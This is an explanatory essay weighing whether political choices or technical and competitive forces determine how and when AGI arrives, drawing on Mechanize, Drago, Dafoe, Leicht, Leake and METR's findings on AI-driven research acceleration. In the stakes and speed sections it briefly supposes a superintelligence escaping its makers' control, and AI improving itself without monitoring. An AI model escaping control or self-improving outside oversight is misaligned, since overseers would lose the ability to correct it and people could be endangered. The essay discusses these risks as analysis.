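# Whether Politics or Technology Determines the Path to AGI

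## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying. People who expect them to succeed disagree about what will determine how soon and how safely AGI arrives, who controls it, and what kind of society follows.

One camp holds that politics mostly determines the path to AGI. It argues that elections, governments and public opinion decide which policies are possible, and that those policies shape how fast AI develops and who holds power afterwards. The policy writer Anton Leicht has made much of this case in essays. The opposing camp expects technical difficulty, computing power and competition to lead to roughly the same outcome under any government, as an essay from the start-up Mechanize argues. People in this camp often also think that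 AI far beyond human ability would be so large a change that present politics hardly matters by comparison.

### The terms

People who argue about AGI do not always mean the same thing by it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define it as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill, and they score AI systems from 0 to 100% using test batteries that psychologists give to people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed which tasks to count or how to add them up. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, and favours definitions built on learning, because one can at least measure how fast a system adapts to a new task.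 The definition in terms of skilled work shares some of this vagueness, so it cannot settle whether AGI came in 2028 or 2030, but it is precise enough for asking what causes AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines misalignment more broadly, as a tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms. It adds that these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Deciding whose intentions count is hardly an engineering matter.

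Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It matters because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and factors such as data, compute and the number of adjustable parameters.

As of December 2026, AI outperforms the best specialists at some intellectual work and trails ordinary professionals at other kinds. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof by computer the next day. Also on 20 November, the non-profit evaluator METR published new test results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty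 et al., 2026). When models had to design evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. It might last months or decades, and much of the disagreement about its length concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three steps. More capable models supply more research labour, the extra labour raises the total research effort, and the extra effort yields more capable models. Any step can be weak. For example, extra labour does not raise the total research effort if progress depends on large experiments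 and there are not enough chips to run them.

Davidson was reacting to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders must take much of the reasoning on trust. Davidson now thinks AI is much more likely to fully automate AI research soon. He is only moderately more inclined to think that progress would then keep accelerating with compute held fixed, since a shortage of chips could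 still slow it later.

### Five outcomes

"The path to AGI" covers five outcomes: whether anyone builds it, when, who does, how safely, and what political and economic order follows. A cause can be primary for one and secondary for another. If a government stops a rival country from buying advanced chips while its own companies carry on as before, the policy might barely change the date of the first AGI but still decide which country has it. If alignment turns out to be easy, the safety of the first AGI would depend little on regulators, but who owns it and who shares in the proceeds would still be unsettled.

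Many confident statements in this debate concern only one of the five questions. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who in 1983 declared a technological "singularity" inevitable, thought people could be surer that it would come than of the process that would bring it about. His claim is about whether it will happen, and doesn't address who would build the technology or what would follow.

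The outcomes also affect each other. The American administration in office will be different in 2030 than in 2028, so even if technology alone set the date of AGI's arrival, that date would help determine which politicians respond to it.

### What counts as politics

State action belongs here: laws, subsidies, trade restrictions, orders to companies. So do elections, public opinion and rivalry between states.

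Company decisions are a borderline case. If they all counted as politics, the political camp would be right by definition, since every model exists because somebody decided to train it, but excluding them all would miss cases where a company is passing on outside pressure. A firm that holds back a model because it failed a test has made a technical or commercial choice, but if the firm does so because its lawyers fear a new regulator, the choice is at least partly political. The sensible test is whether the company would have decided otherwise under a different government or public mood. This is often hard to establish, since the firm itself may not know.

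### Three meanings of "primary"

People who argue about whether politics or technology determines the path to AGI use "primary" in three ordinary senses. A factor may be primary because the outcome would have differed without it, because it explains most of the variation in the outcome, or because people can still change it. For a wheat harvest, each sense picks out a different factor. There would be no harvest without soil, but the soil is the same every year, and rainfall explains most of the difference between a good year and a bad one. The farmer can change neither of these, but can change the seed and the irrigation.

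The sense that concerns variation is the slipperiest, and an illustration with invented numbers shows why. Let the arrival date of AGI be the sum of two independent parts: a technical date, when AGI would arrive if no government or public interfered, and a political delay. Forecasters are unsure of both. Write T for the standard deviation of the technical date (a measure of how widely the plausible values spread) and P for that of the delay. Variances of independent quantities add, so

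political share of the variance = P² / (P² + T²).

If P is 2 years and T is 6 years, the political share is 4/(4 + 36), or 10%. If T is 1 year instead, the share is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The political share therefore rises as technical uncertainty shrinks, even if nothing about politics changes. Someone who said in 2015 that elections barely mattered to AGI forecasts and someone who says they matter a lot when AGI looks close could both be right.

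The share also doesn't answer the question in its other two senses. If everyone knew that politics would delay AGI by exactly ten years, the delay would explain 0% of the uncertainty about the date, even though AGI would come a decade sooner without it. A law that delays AGI by one year has the same effect whether the political share is 10% or 80%, and a voter who wants to affect the date can't do so by making the technical problem harder.

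The example's weakest assumption is that the two parts are independent. Rapid progress may provoke restrictions, in which case early technical dates would go with long political delays. If the correlation is −0.5, and the standard deviations are 1 year for T and 2 years for P, the total variance falls to 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. The political part alone has a variance of 4, which is more than the total, so it no longer makes sense to call it a "share". In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of dependence. He argues that societies respond to what they think is coming, and that the anticipation of very powerful AI could cause a social rupture before the technology itself does.

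### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely shapes society, whatever people choose. The term is mostly pejorative. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to make it useful again by treating it as a family of claims that all give more weight than usual to technology's tendencies to develop autonomously and to shape social life. Someone can accept one of these tendencies and doubt the other. For example, a weapon that exists only because a ministry paid for it did not develop by its own logic, but it may still transform war.

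Jedlička distinguishes a strong form of technological determinism, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, in which influence runs both ways but technical momentum has the greater effect. He thinks determinism helps keep physical and energy limits in view and map the likely routes of progress, but that it plays down what individuals and organised groups do. He criticises scenarios in which AI leads society to catastrophe without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have behaved in earlier technological upheavals. He describes these historical parallels as heuristic, and they give much more reason to expect resistance than to expect it to succeed.

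Dafoe proposed that determinists and their critics can each be right at a different scale. People make visible choices in a single laboratory or legislature, but competition may cancel out many of those choices over decades and across many countries. The mechanism he offered, "military–economic adaptationism", is roughly that states and economies that adopt a powerful technology gain on those that refuse it. The refusers must then copy them or lose ground, which narrows the range of workable societies regardless of what anyone prefers.

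This makes rivalry between states hard to classify, because it is clearly political, but in Dafoe's account it also makes the path deterministic. Political contingency is the claim that the outcome depends on political events that might have turned out differently. A particular rivalry supports that claim only if it could have gone otherwise, for example through a treaty or a change of government, and not if any plausible set of leaders would have ended up in the same race.

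### The quarrel about history underneath

Opinions on that last point tend to depend on how people interpret history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reviews more than a century of writing on accelerating technology and concludes that disputes over AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, and to a smaller degree about the machines. It sorts the writers into "transformationalists", who expect AI to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it, and divides each group by how certain its members claim to be.

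The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long argued about whether technological progress will stay exponential. Kurzweil agrees that any one technology grows fast and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks each new technology starts a steeper curve, which keeps overall progress exponential. Modis thinks overall progress also follows an S-curve, and that we are in the middle of it. Much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book came from Modis's own research, so their disagreement can hardly be about the facts. Both ways of extrapolating have produced poor forecasts. The historian Henry Adams, an early believer in acceleration, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted a curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

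Fisher and Severini say every position depends on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outrun bottlenecks. If bottlenecks grow faster, the result is stagnation. If innovations grow faster, the result is something like Kurzweil's future, and if the two keep pace, it is steady growth. They say none of the three questions can be answered by scientific proof.

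That looks too strong now, at least for the short run. The economist Daron Acemoglu, one of their skeptics, argued that where nobody can specify the desired outcome well, AI will mostly learn from what humans do and will not surpass them. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a proof, and AI has gone beyond what any human had managed. METR's results on designing evaluations, where success is a matter of judgment, fit Acemoglu's expectation so far. Tests can evidently inform parts of this dispute, even if they cannot settle where technology is heading over a century.

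Their study is also a reading of selected texts, and it is about whether AGI will transform society, which most people who argue about politics and AGI already accept. Still, the same point applies to their argument. Anyone who says that no government has ever held back a profitable technology, or that governments do it all the time, is generalising from past cases, and the conclusion depends heavily on which cases they choose.

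Fisher and Severini argue that if enough states and companies believe AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to try to build it first, and their efforts may make the belief come true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a more general point from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". From the outside, a laboratory that hurries because its managers think AGI is inevitable looks much like one forced to hurry by competition, and none of these writers offers a measurement that would distinguish the two.

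## Arguments that technology and competition settle the path

The belief that AGI is inevitable can speed up its development, whether or not the belief is true. People who think it is true, or nearly true, give different arguments for it. Some argue that AGI will arrive whatever anyone chooses. Others argue that surviving superintelligence matters so much that it hardly matters which government or company builds it. Still others expect takeoff to be over before any legislature could respond. These arguments concern different parts of the path, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

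### Inevitability

The fullest statement comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate every job in the economy, and they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, which slows the water without changing where it ends up. Their argument has roughly four premises:

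1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so discoveries come in a logical order that nobody designed.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the next discovery.
3. Governments can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, but they cannot hold back one that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
4. AI that replaces human workers altogether offers such an advantage, and tools that only assist workers cannot match it.

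If all this is true, full automation is coming, and people can choose only whether to speed it up or wait for someone else to do so. Full automation includes physical jobs, so it requires more than AGI, but it is hard to see how it could happen without AGI.

The evidence that discoveries follow soon after their prerequisites consists largely of simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues also cite the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the dominant pattern in science. He called discoveries made by only one person "the residual cases, requiring special explanation".

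These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Bell, the world would probably have had Gray's telephone. The cases are much weaker evidence about the influence of laws, funding and institutions, because the rival inventors usually worked under similar ones. The record is also skewed, because inventions that nobody pursued produced no patent filings.

In a toy calculation, ten independent teams each have a 20% chance of making some discovery in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If one team closes, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. If a new rule instead halves every team's chance to 10%, it falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Even under that rule, two or more teams would succeed in about a quarter of years, so Merton's pattern of multiple independent discovery would still be easy to find. The pattern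 is therefore weak evidence about what a restriction on everyone could do.

The example closest to AGI is GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue that enough compute to train such a model first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and this short delay suggests that compute was the main constraint on such models. But this is a single case, and the chips existed in such numbers only because people had chosen to make and buy them.

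In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago lists other choices behind the present boom. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. It then released ChatGPT, which most people inside the company did not expect to succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought AGI decades closer, and he notes that experts' estimates of the wait have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But estimates also shrink when forecasters discover that a problem was easier than they thought. Companies and donors made these choices, and it isn't obvious that any of them would have gone differently under another government. The choices are therefore evidence against determinism, but only weak evidence that politics determines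 the path.

Barnett and colleagues draw their remaining evidence from isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, hereditary nobles, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that the problems a society faces often have only one efficient solution. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Incas had domesticated llamas but carried goods on the animals' backs rather than in carts. Some historians attribute the absence of wheeled transport to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago rejects this explanation because people can push carts themselves.

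*No True Scotland*, which collects surprising cases of divergence among premodern societies, concludes that the viable branches of the technological tree are "broader and more numerous than we'd naively assume". It also notes that such cases may tell us little about modern technology. That doubt is reasonable, but it also weakens the Mechanize essay's evidence from isolated peoples. A society could do without carts for centuries as long as no rival with carts lived nearby. Modern states watch one another constantly, which makes it harder to stay different. If so, competition and copying are what make modern states adopt similar technology, and the history of isolated peoples is not much evidence that they will.

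### Competition as a filter

Dafoe's military–economic adaptationism supplies the mechanism that the Aztec comparison lacks. In his account, those who refuse a powerful technology must copy the adopters or lose ground. The process resembles natural selection because, after enough rounds of conquest, coercion and undercutting, nearly everyone left is an adopter, even if nobody wanted that result.

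The strength of competitive pressure on states depends on world politics. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion. In their account, the structure of the international system determines how much states compete, and competition makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed adoption. The pressure therefore varies over time and acts through leaders' decisions. Their study concerns adoption, mostly of technology from abroad, and a country copying a proven technology is in a different position from one deciding whether to build the first AGI.

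The filter works only if at least one country builds AGI. If every country able to build it declined at once, none would fall behind the others. It may be very hard for them to trust each other enough to do that, but the filter alone does not show that it is impossible.

The argument from competition also assumes that the technology helps whoever adopts it. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would make them neither richer nor safer, and a government that was sure this would happen would have little reason to race to build one. But governments are not sure, and as long as it seems possible that somebody could control a superintelligence, each has reason to fear that a rival will. Disagreement about how hard alignment is therefore gives them more reason to race.

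Technologies used across the whole economy, such as steam power and electricity, tended to take a long time to change warfare, and did so partly by making economies more productive. A country could therefore refuse such a technology for years before it suffered much. AGI might bring advantages sooner, and a country that refused it would then suffer sooner.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes in *The Future of Humanity* that, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the technological completion conjecture, and it does not depend on rivalry. Bostrom reasons that neglect only postpones a capability, because people may reach it by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route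 so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued.

The completion conjecture implies that AGI, if possible, will come unless research stops. But it sets no date, so AGI could arrive in 2030 or 2300 and fit it equally well. Bostrom adds that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and cultures around them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. He allows that a rerun of human history might have had no industrial revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions. Barnett and colleagues make the much stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the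 same order and manner, regardless of its choices. Someone can accept the completion conjecture and still think that politics will decide almost everything people alive today will see of AGI.

### What survives of the inevitability argument

Drago mainly objects that the thesis's authors narrow it when they defend it. They first say that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" when the conditions are right, but when they discuss nuclear power and human cloning, they say only technologies with a quick, overwhelming advantage are unstoppable. He also calls the narrower thesis unfalsifiable, because its defenders can decide how important a technology must have been after seeing whether people developed it.

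The thesis does narrow, but this weakens it less than Drago suggests, because AGI is a clear candidate for a technology with overwhelming advantages. Drago is half right that the thesis is unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues could have said in advance how large an advantage must be and how soon it must arrive. If a technology met that standard and every capable country still left it alone for, say, fifty years, that would count heavily against the thesis. But they set no such standard. They grant that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, then set it aside because its competitive benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive. That may well be true of cloning, but the thesis is hard to test if its deadline can be adjusted.

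Drago's stronger objection is that people can create good substitutes, which Barnett and colleagues treat as something a society either has or lacks. His example is renewable energy, which subsidies supported until it could compete with fossil fuels. Deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others in this way is called differential technological development. Drago wants to do the same for AI that makes workers more productive, as a substitute for AI that replaces them.

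It is uncertain whether that substitute could compete. Barnett and colleagues compare a cleaner who uses a vacuum cleaner with a robot that cleans alone. The vacuum cleaner needs a human in every room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago expects assistive AI to have more customers, which would let its makers learn and improve faster, but he admits that he can't guarantee success. He also relied partly on how clumsy autonomous AI agents were in 2025, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that they have become much more useful since. Both sides also have commercial interests. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, builds AI that serves individual users, and the Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job.

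Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology that they cannot forgo entirely. They also urge readers to bring full automation forward, because it could produce medical cures that extend billions of lives. This advice makes sense only if people can change the date. Drago mocks them for urging something they consider inevitable, observing that Calvin preached and Marx wrote pamphlets for things they held to be certain. The position isn't really contradictory, since people can work to hasten something that is bound to happen. But then human choice helps determine when AGI arrives, and the date may affect which country leads and how much alignment research is finished by then.

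The inevitability argument therefore works best as a fairly strong case that someone will build AGI, provided that AGI is possible and research continues. On timing, it shows only that AGI cannot come before its prerequisites and may come soon after them if nobody interferes. It suggests that no single inventor or firm is indispensable, but leaves open how much depends on who builds AGI first. It gives no reason to expect AGI to be safe or unsafe. It supports the prediction that human labour will struggle to compete once AGI exists, but it doesn't establish who would own the machines.

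### Stakes

Someone who thinks elections will change a good deal about AGI might still consider those changes trivial compared with whether people live or die. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher and co-founder of the research organisation Orthogonal, wishes people realised how useless money will be after a technological singularity: "Either we die or we get a utopia". Leake thinks earlier wealth is unlikely to matter in the utopia.

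The argument assumes that a superintelligence would control nearly everything that happens after it is built. If its builders fail to align it, everyone dies. If they succeed, they can give everyone an extraordinarily good life, and it makes little difference which company or country they belong to, because the differences between good futures are small compared with the difference between any of them and extinction. Almost everything then depends on whether people learn to build an aligned superintelligence before anyone builds an unaligned one, and money and political office are useful only for influencing which happens first.

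Whether the choice of builder matters more than improving the odds of alignment depends on how much the builders' worlds would differ in value. If s is the probability of successful alignment and V is the value of the world a particular builder would then create, with extinction counting as zero, the expected value is s × V. If one builder's world is worth 100, a rival's is worth 95, and s is 50% for both, getting the better builder adds 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 points, while raising that builder's s by ten percentage points adds 10. If the rival's world is worth only 20, getting the better builder adds 0.5 × 80, or 40 points, and the choice of builder matters more.

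The builders may also differ in how careful they are. If both would create a world worth 100 points, but one has a 60% chance of succeeding at alignment and the other 40%, the choice between them is worth 20 points. Even someone who cared only about survival would therefore have strong views about who should be in charge.

An aligned AI pursues the aims its makers intend. Those may be generous, vain or cruel, so alignment alone does not support the premise that any builder of an aligned AI would produce a good world. The best defence of the premise is that if a superintelligence can make everybody rich at trivial cost, its builder needs only a little goodwill to do it. A builder who has won also has no rivals to fear, and fear of losing power explains much of the harm that rulers do. Leake judges that nobody should prefer extinction to the risk of someone aligning a superintelligence to values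 that include making some beings suffer, because that risk is so small.

Cruelty is only part of the problem. A builder might sincerely believe that everyone should live under one religion, or might spend most of the universe's resources on status contests with a few peers and keep everyone else merely comfortable. Abundance also can't resolve direct conflicts between aims, such as when one person wants a universe without suffering and another wants wild nature, including predators, to spread across it.

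Leake's proposals show how much remains to be decided after alignment. One of them starts from the values of one person or a small group and works out what they would want given unlimited time to think. Leake would choose people who want everyone's values satisfied, and says that finding someone reasonable whose good intentions will last is a social and psychological problem that seems much smaller than the technical problem it replaces. It may be smaller, but choosing the person whose values will govern everyone else is still a political decision. Leake would also divide the future according to what would have been fair, so that Vladimir Putin would get some of what he wants, but less than his present power could secure for him. A builder with a different idea of fairness could solve alignment just as completely and divide the future differently.

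The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also believes that a few superintelligent systems would eventually control almost everything, from robot armies to the information people see, so he thinks it matters a great deal who chooses their values. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he gave odds of roughly 25 to 30% to a future in which countries coordinate on AI, check each other's compliance through the hardware, and decide democratically what superintelligent AIs should value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the "all or nothing" view that alignment decides everything, which it describes as common among people who expect superintelligence. It argues that preparation for AGI should cover a wider range of challenges and opportunities.

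Even if all its premises are granted, the stakes argument ranks outcomes by importance without explaining what causes them. If survival depends on which problem researchers solve first, then anything that changes the relative speed of progress on those problems could be decisive, including public money for alignment research or a law that slows everyone down. Leake sees this kind of influence in what companies do, and criticizes OpenAI most for turning its models into widely available products and starting a public frenzy, when keeping them internal would have left more time to solve alignment.

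The argument is mainly about how safely AGI arrives. Its only point about who builds AGI and what order results is that the differences are small, and this is its weakest point. It gives no reason to think that anyone will build AGI, or will do so by a particular time.

### Speed

Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few months, the takeoff would be over before most legislatures had finished their hearings, and the technology and the people running the laboratories would determine the outcome.

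AI has already advanced quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on difficult science questions, and that later models outscored doctoral-level experts on them. These test gains do not show how long a takeoff would last.

The argument's strength depends almost entirely on that length. Americans elect a House of Representatives every 24 months. If a takeoff begins at a random point in the cycle and lasts L months, the chance that it includes a House election is L/24, capped at 1. The chance is 25% for a six-month takeoff and 75% for an eighteen-month one. Presidential elections come every 48 months, so the corresponding chances are 12.5% and 37.5%. A ten-year takeoff would include five House elections and two or three presidential ones, and voters could change their minds more than once.

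*time to think about asi constitutions* mentions speculation that the transition from AGI to superintelligence could take months or a small number of years. Voters would probably have no say in a takeoff lasting months, but they might replace the government halfway through one lasting years. Davidson's point about chips matters here because a shortage could prolong the takeoff and give legislatures more time.

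A milder version of the argument does not assume a sudden takeoff. If capabilities now advance about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, a law that takes three years to pass would pass after what used to be six years of progress. If they advanced ten times as fast, it would pass after what used to be thirty. On this view, lawmaking loses influence gradually rather than at a single point.

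Governments can also act without passing new laws. A president who already has the legal authority can sign an order in a day, so a short takeoff would sideline parliaments and voters more than it would the executive.

Takeoff starts from roughly human-level AI, so somebody has already built AGI by the time it begins. The speed argument therefore applies only to the safety of what follows and the political order that results, and only to the choices about them that people have left until then. It does not address whether AGI is built, when, or who builds it first.

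A fast takeoff does not determine the choices people make before it begins, including who owns the largest stocks of chips, how well laboratories guard their models, what a government may order without a new law, and whether rival countries can inspect each other's data centres. These decisions matter more if takeoff is fast, since nobody will have time to revise them. *time to think about asi constitutions* makes this point about the principles that should guide a superintelligence, and proposes working on them now in case a rapid transition leaves no time later.

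Acting early is also difficult, because voters and legislators would have to accept sacrifices now over a danger they have not yet seen, and rules that suit this year's models may not suit next year's. Governments may wait too long, but predicting that they will is a claim about political will, which is a different argument from saying that the technology leaves no choice.

A fast takeoff would also weaken the argument that competition makes individual builders unimportant. Competition makes societies alike because those that fall behind have time to copy the leaders. If the leading laboratory could go from AGI to superintelligence in a few months, its rivals might never catch up. A small early lead could then decide who controls superintelligence, and it would matter greatly which government had authority over that laboratory at the time.

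## Arguments that political choices steer the path

In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, an essay from early 2025, Leicht starts from the observation that we can make a fair guess at which country will host the leading laboratory when AGI arrives, but it is harder to guess who will govern that country or what its voters will tolerate. He thought building AGI might already be only an engineering problem, while the politics had barely begun. He examines the politics of building AGI, spreading it through a national economy, and spreading it between countries.

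### Building AGI

Companies that want to build AGI need permits for data centres, electricity to run them, and investors who trust that the rules will hold. Governments can supply or withhold much of this, and Leicht thinks American support could vanish quickly.

One argument is that AI policy could change when a different party wins power. By 2025 much of the technology elite had openly sided with the Republicans, which gave Democrats a motive to undo whatever the industry had gained. In an April 2025 interview for *The political economy of AI*, Leicht predicted very restrictive policy if Democrats could blame job losses or some AI-driven harm on the administration's light regulation. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans would find it harder to turn against AI while in office, because doing so would split their alliance between the technology right and Trump's populist base and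 cost them donors.

Accidents can also turn opinion against a technology. Leicht gives the example of nuclear power, whose growth stalled in the United States after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Soviet leaders grew wary of it after Chernobyl in 1986. These setbacks came even though both superpowers had strong military and economic reasons to want the technology. A war could also disrupt AI development, because a government fighting China might divert scarce electricity and military attention to whatever promised an immediate advantage.

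These mechanisms make it plausible that politics could change the date of AGI and which country gets it first, but they don't show by how much. A new majority matters only if it treats AI differently from the old one and does so early enough. It is also unclear whether anyone would be directing these changes. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* (2026) that once the public cares about AI, policy follows the general political mood more than the merits of the case. Consumer prices could then affect whether an AI bill passes more than anything AI systems do.

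In a 2025 post on "homeostatic" progress, Leicht argued that rapid AI progress slows itself down by causing organisational strain, harder trade-offs over compute and more public backlash. Jedlička likewise faults two scenarios of gradual loss of control to AI because they include only feedback that makes matters worse. If they are right, the technical and political influences on when AGI arrives are not independent.

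### Spreading AGI through an economy

In 2024, American ports seemed for about two months to have a path to automation, until the longshoremen's union, whose members load and unload ships, blocked it. People who expect AI to overcome resistance from displaced workers usually count on economic gains, foreign competition and the workers' declining influence. Leicht points out that port automation had all three in its favour and still failed. He expects AI to displace many more workers who will resist it, and expects them to be richer and more visible than dockworkers.

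They may also have less leverage. Dockworkers can stop a country's trade by striking, whereas an employer can do without junior lawyers by not hiring any. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a study covering several countries, found that political messages about AI's economic effects moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to engage in political action. People who have lost a job may react quite differently from people who have read a message, but the result is a reason to doubt that anger about AI will easily become organised resistance.

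The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect institutions to set the speed of AI's spread, but mainly because institutions change slowly. In a statement quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, they say their view, "AI as normal technology", "rejects technological determinism" and stresses the role of institutions in shaping AI's path. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains the stages they distinguish. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading most law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

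Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not depend on any particular model being weak. Their 2025 companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that readers who came to favour the thesis after GPT-5's disappointing release may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 do not refute it. The better test of the thesis is how fast organisations put those models to use.

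The latest statement of the view is *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written jointly in November 2025 with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid takeoff. The two sides expect an economic impact comparable to the internet's, while AI systems keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. They also agree that governments need the capacity to track AI development and that nobody should run recursive self-improvement unmonitored.

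Slow institutions have the least influence over recursive self-improvement, because a laboratory can use its own models for research without waiting for law firms, hospitals or unions to adopt them. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is already happening. A company could therefore develop AGI early, with adoption elsewhere following slowly.

Public anger might have the same uneven effect. In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht said that 10% unemployment would definitely lead to a pause on deploying AI, but not necessarily on developing it. Companies could then keep their models in-house and use them to build better ones. Losing income from customers might slow their research, but the voters who demanded the pause would not have intended to delay AGI.

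### Spreading AGI between countries

Leicht expects the United States and China to ration advanced AI by default. They would guard model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), restrict the sale of chips and keep military uses mostly to themselves. Countries without access might think they were on "death ground", a position from which an army must fight or perish. Some might submit to an AI power in return for access. Others might turn to sabotage or war before the gap became too wide to close. Leicht compares this to Germany in 1914, which feared Russia's growing military strength, and to Israel in 1967, which struck first as Egypt built up its forces.

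Such countries might therefore attack the leaders, rather than copy them or lose ground as in Dafoe's account. Data centres are large targets that cannot move. Few countries would dare attack a nuclear-armed power openly, so sabotage seems more likely than war. The danger also depends on whether outsiders believe they will share in the benefits. One American president could offer them access and the next could withdraw it, so this part of the path seems to depend more on politics than the general pressure to compete does.

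Political steering takes time. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht concedes that most of his argument there fails if AGI leads to a rapid intelligence explosion, a very fast takeoff driven by AI improving AI. He expected getting from AGI to superintelligence to take years at least. States could use those years to shape superintelligence, because frontier AI needs so much compute and electricity that it is hard to hide.

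METR's findings make the concession more damaging to his argument than it looked in 2025. It most weakens his case about the spread of AGI, since unions, angry voters and frightened neighbours need time to act. It also seriously weakens his advice to wait until AGI is in wide use before working out detailed policies for superintelligence. He reasons that politicians will then take the subject seriously and the technical outlook will be clearer, but if takeoff lasts only months, there may be no time to do that work.

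### Small causes

Some critics of the Mechanize essay object that it ignores how much can depend on one person. They say historical influence follows a power law, meaning that a small share of people and events accounts for most of it. In one common power law, the top 20% of cases account for 80% of the total, and the top 1% account for just over half.

The critics' main example is Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine under depth-charge attack. The critics argue that advanced civilisation might have ended if either man had decided differently. They add that as such moments accumulate, technological histories diverge instead of converging.

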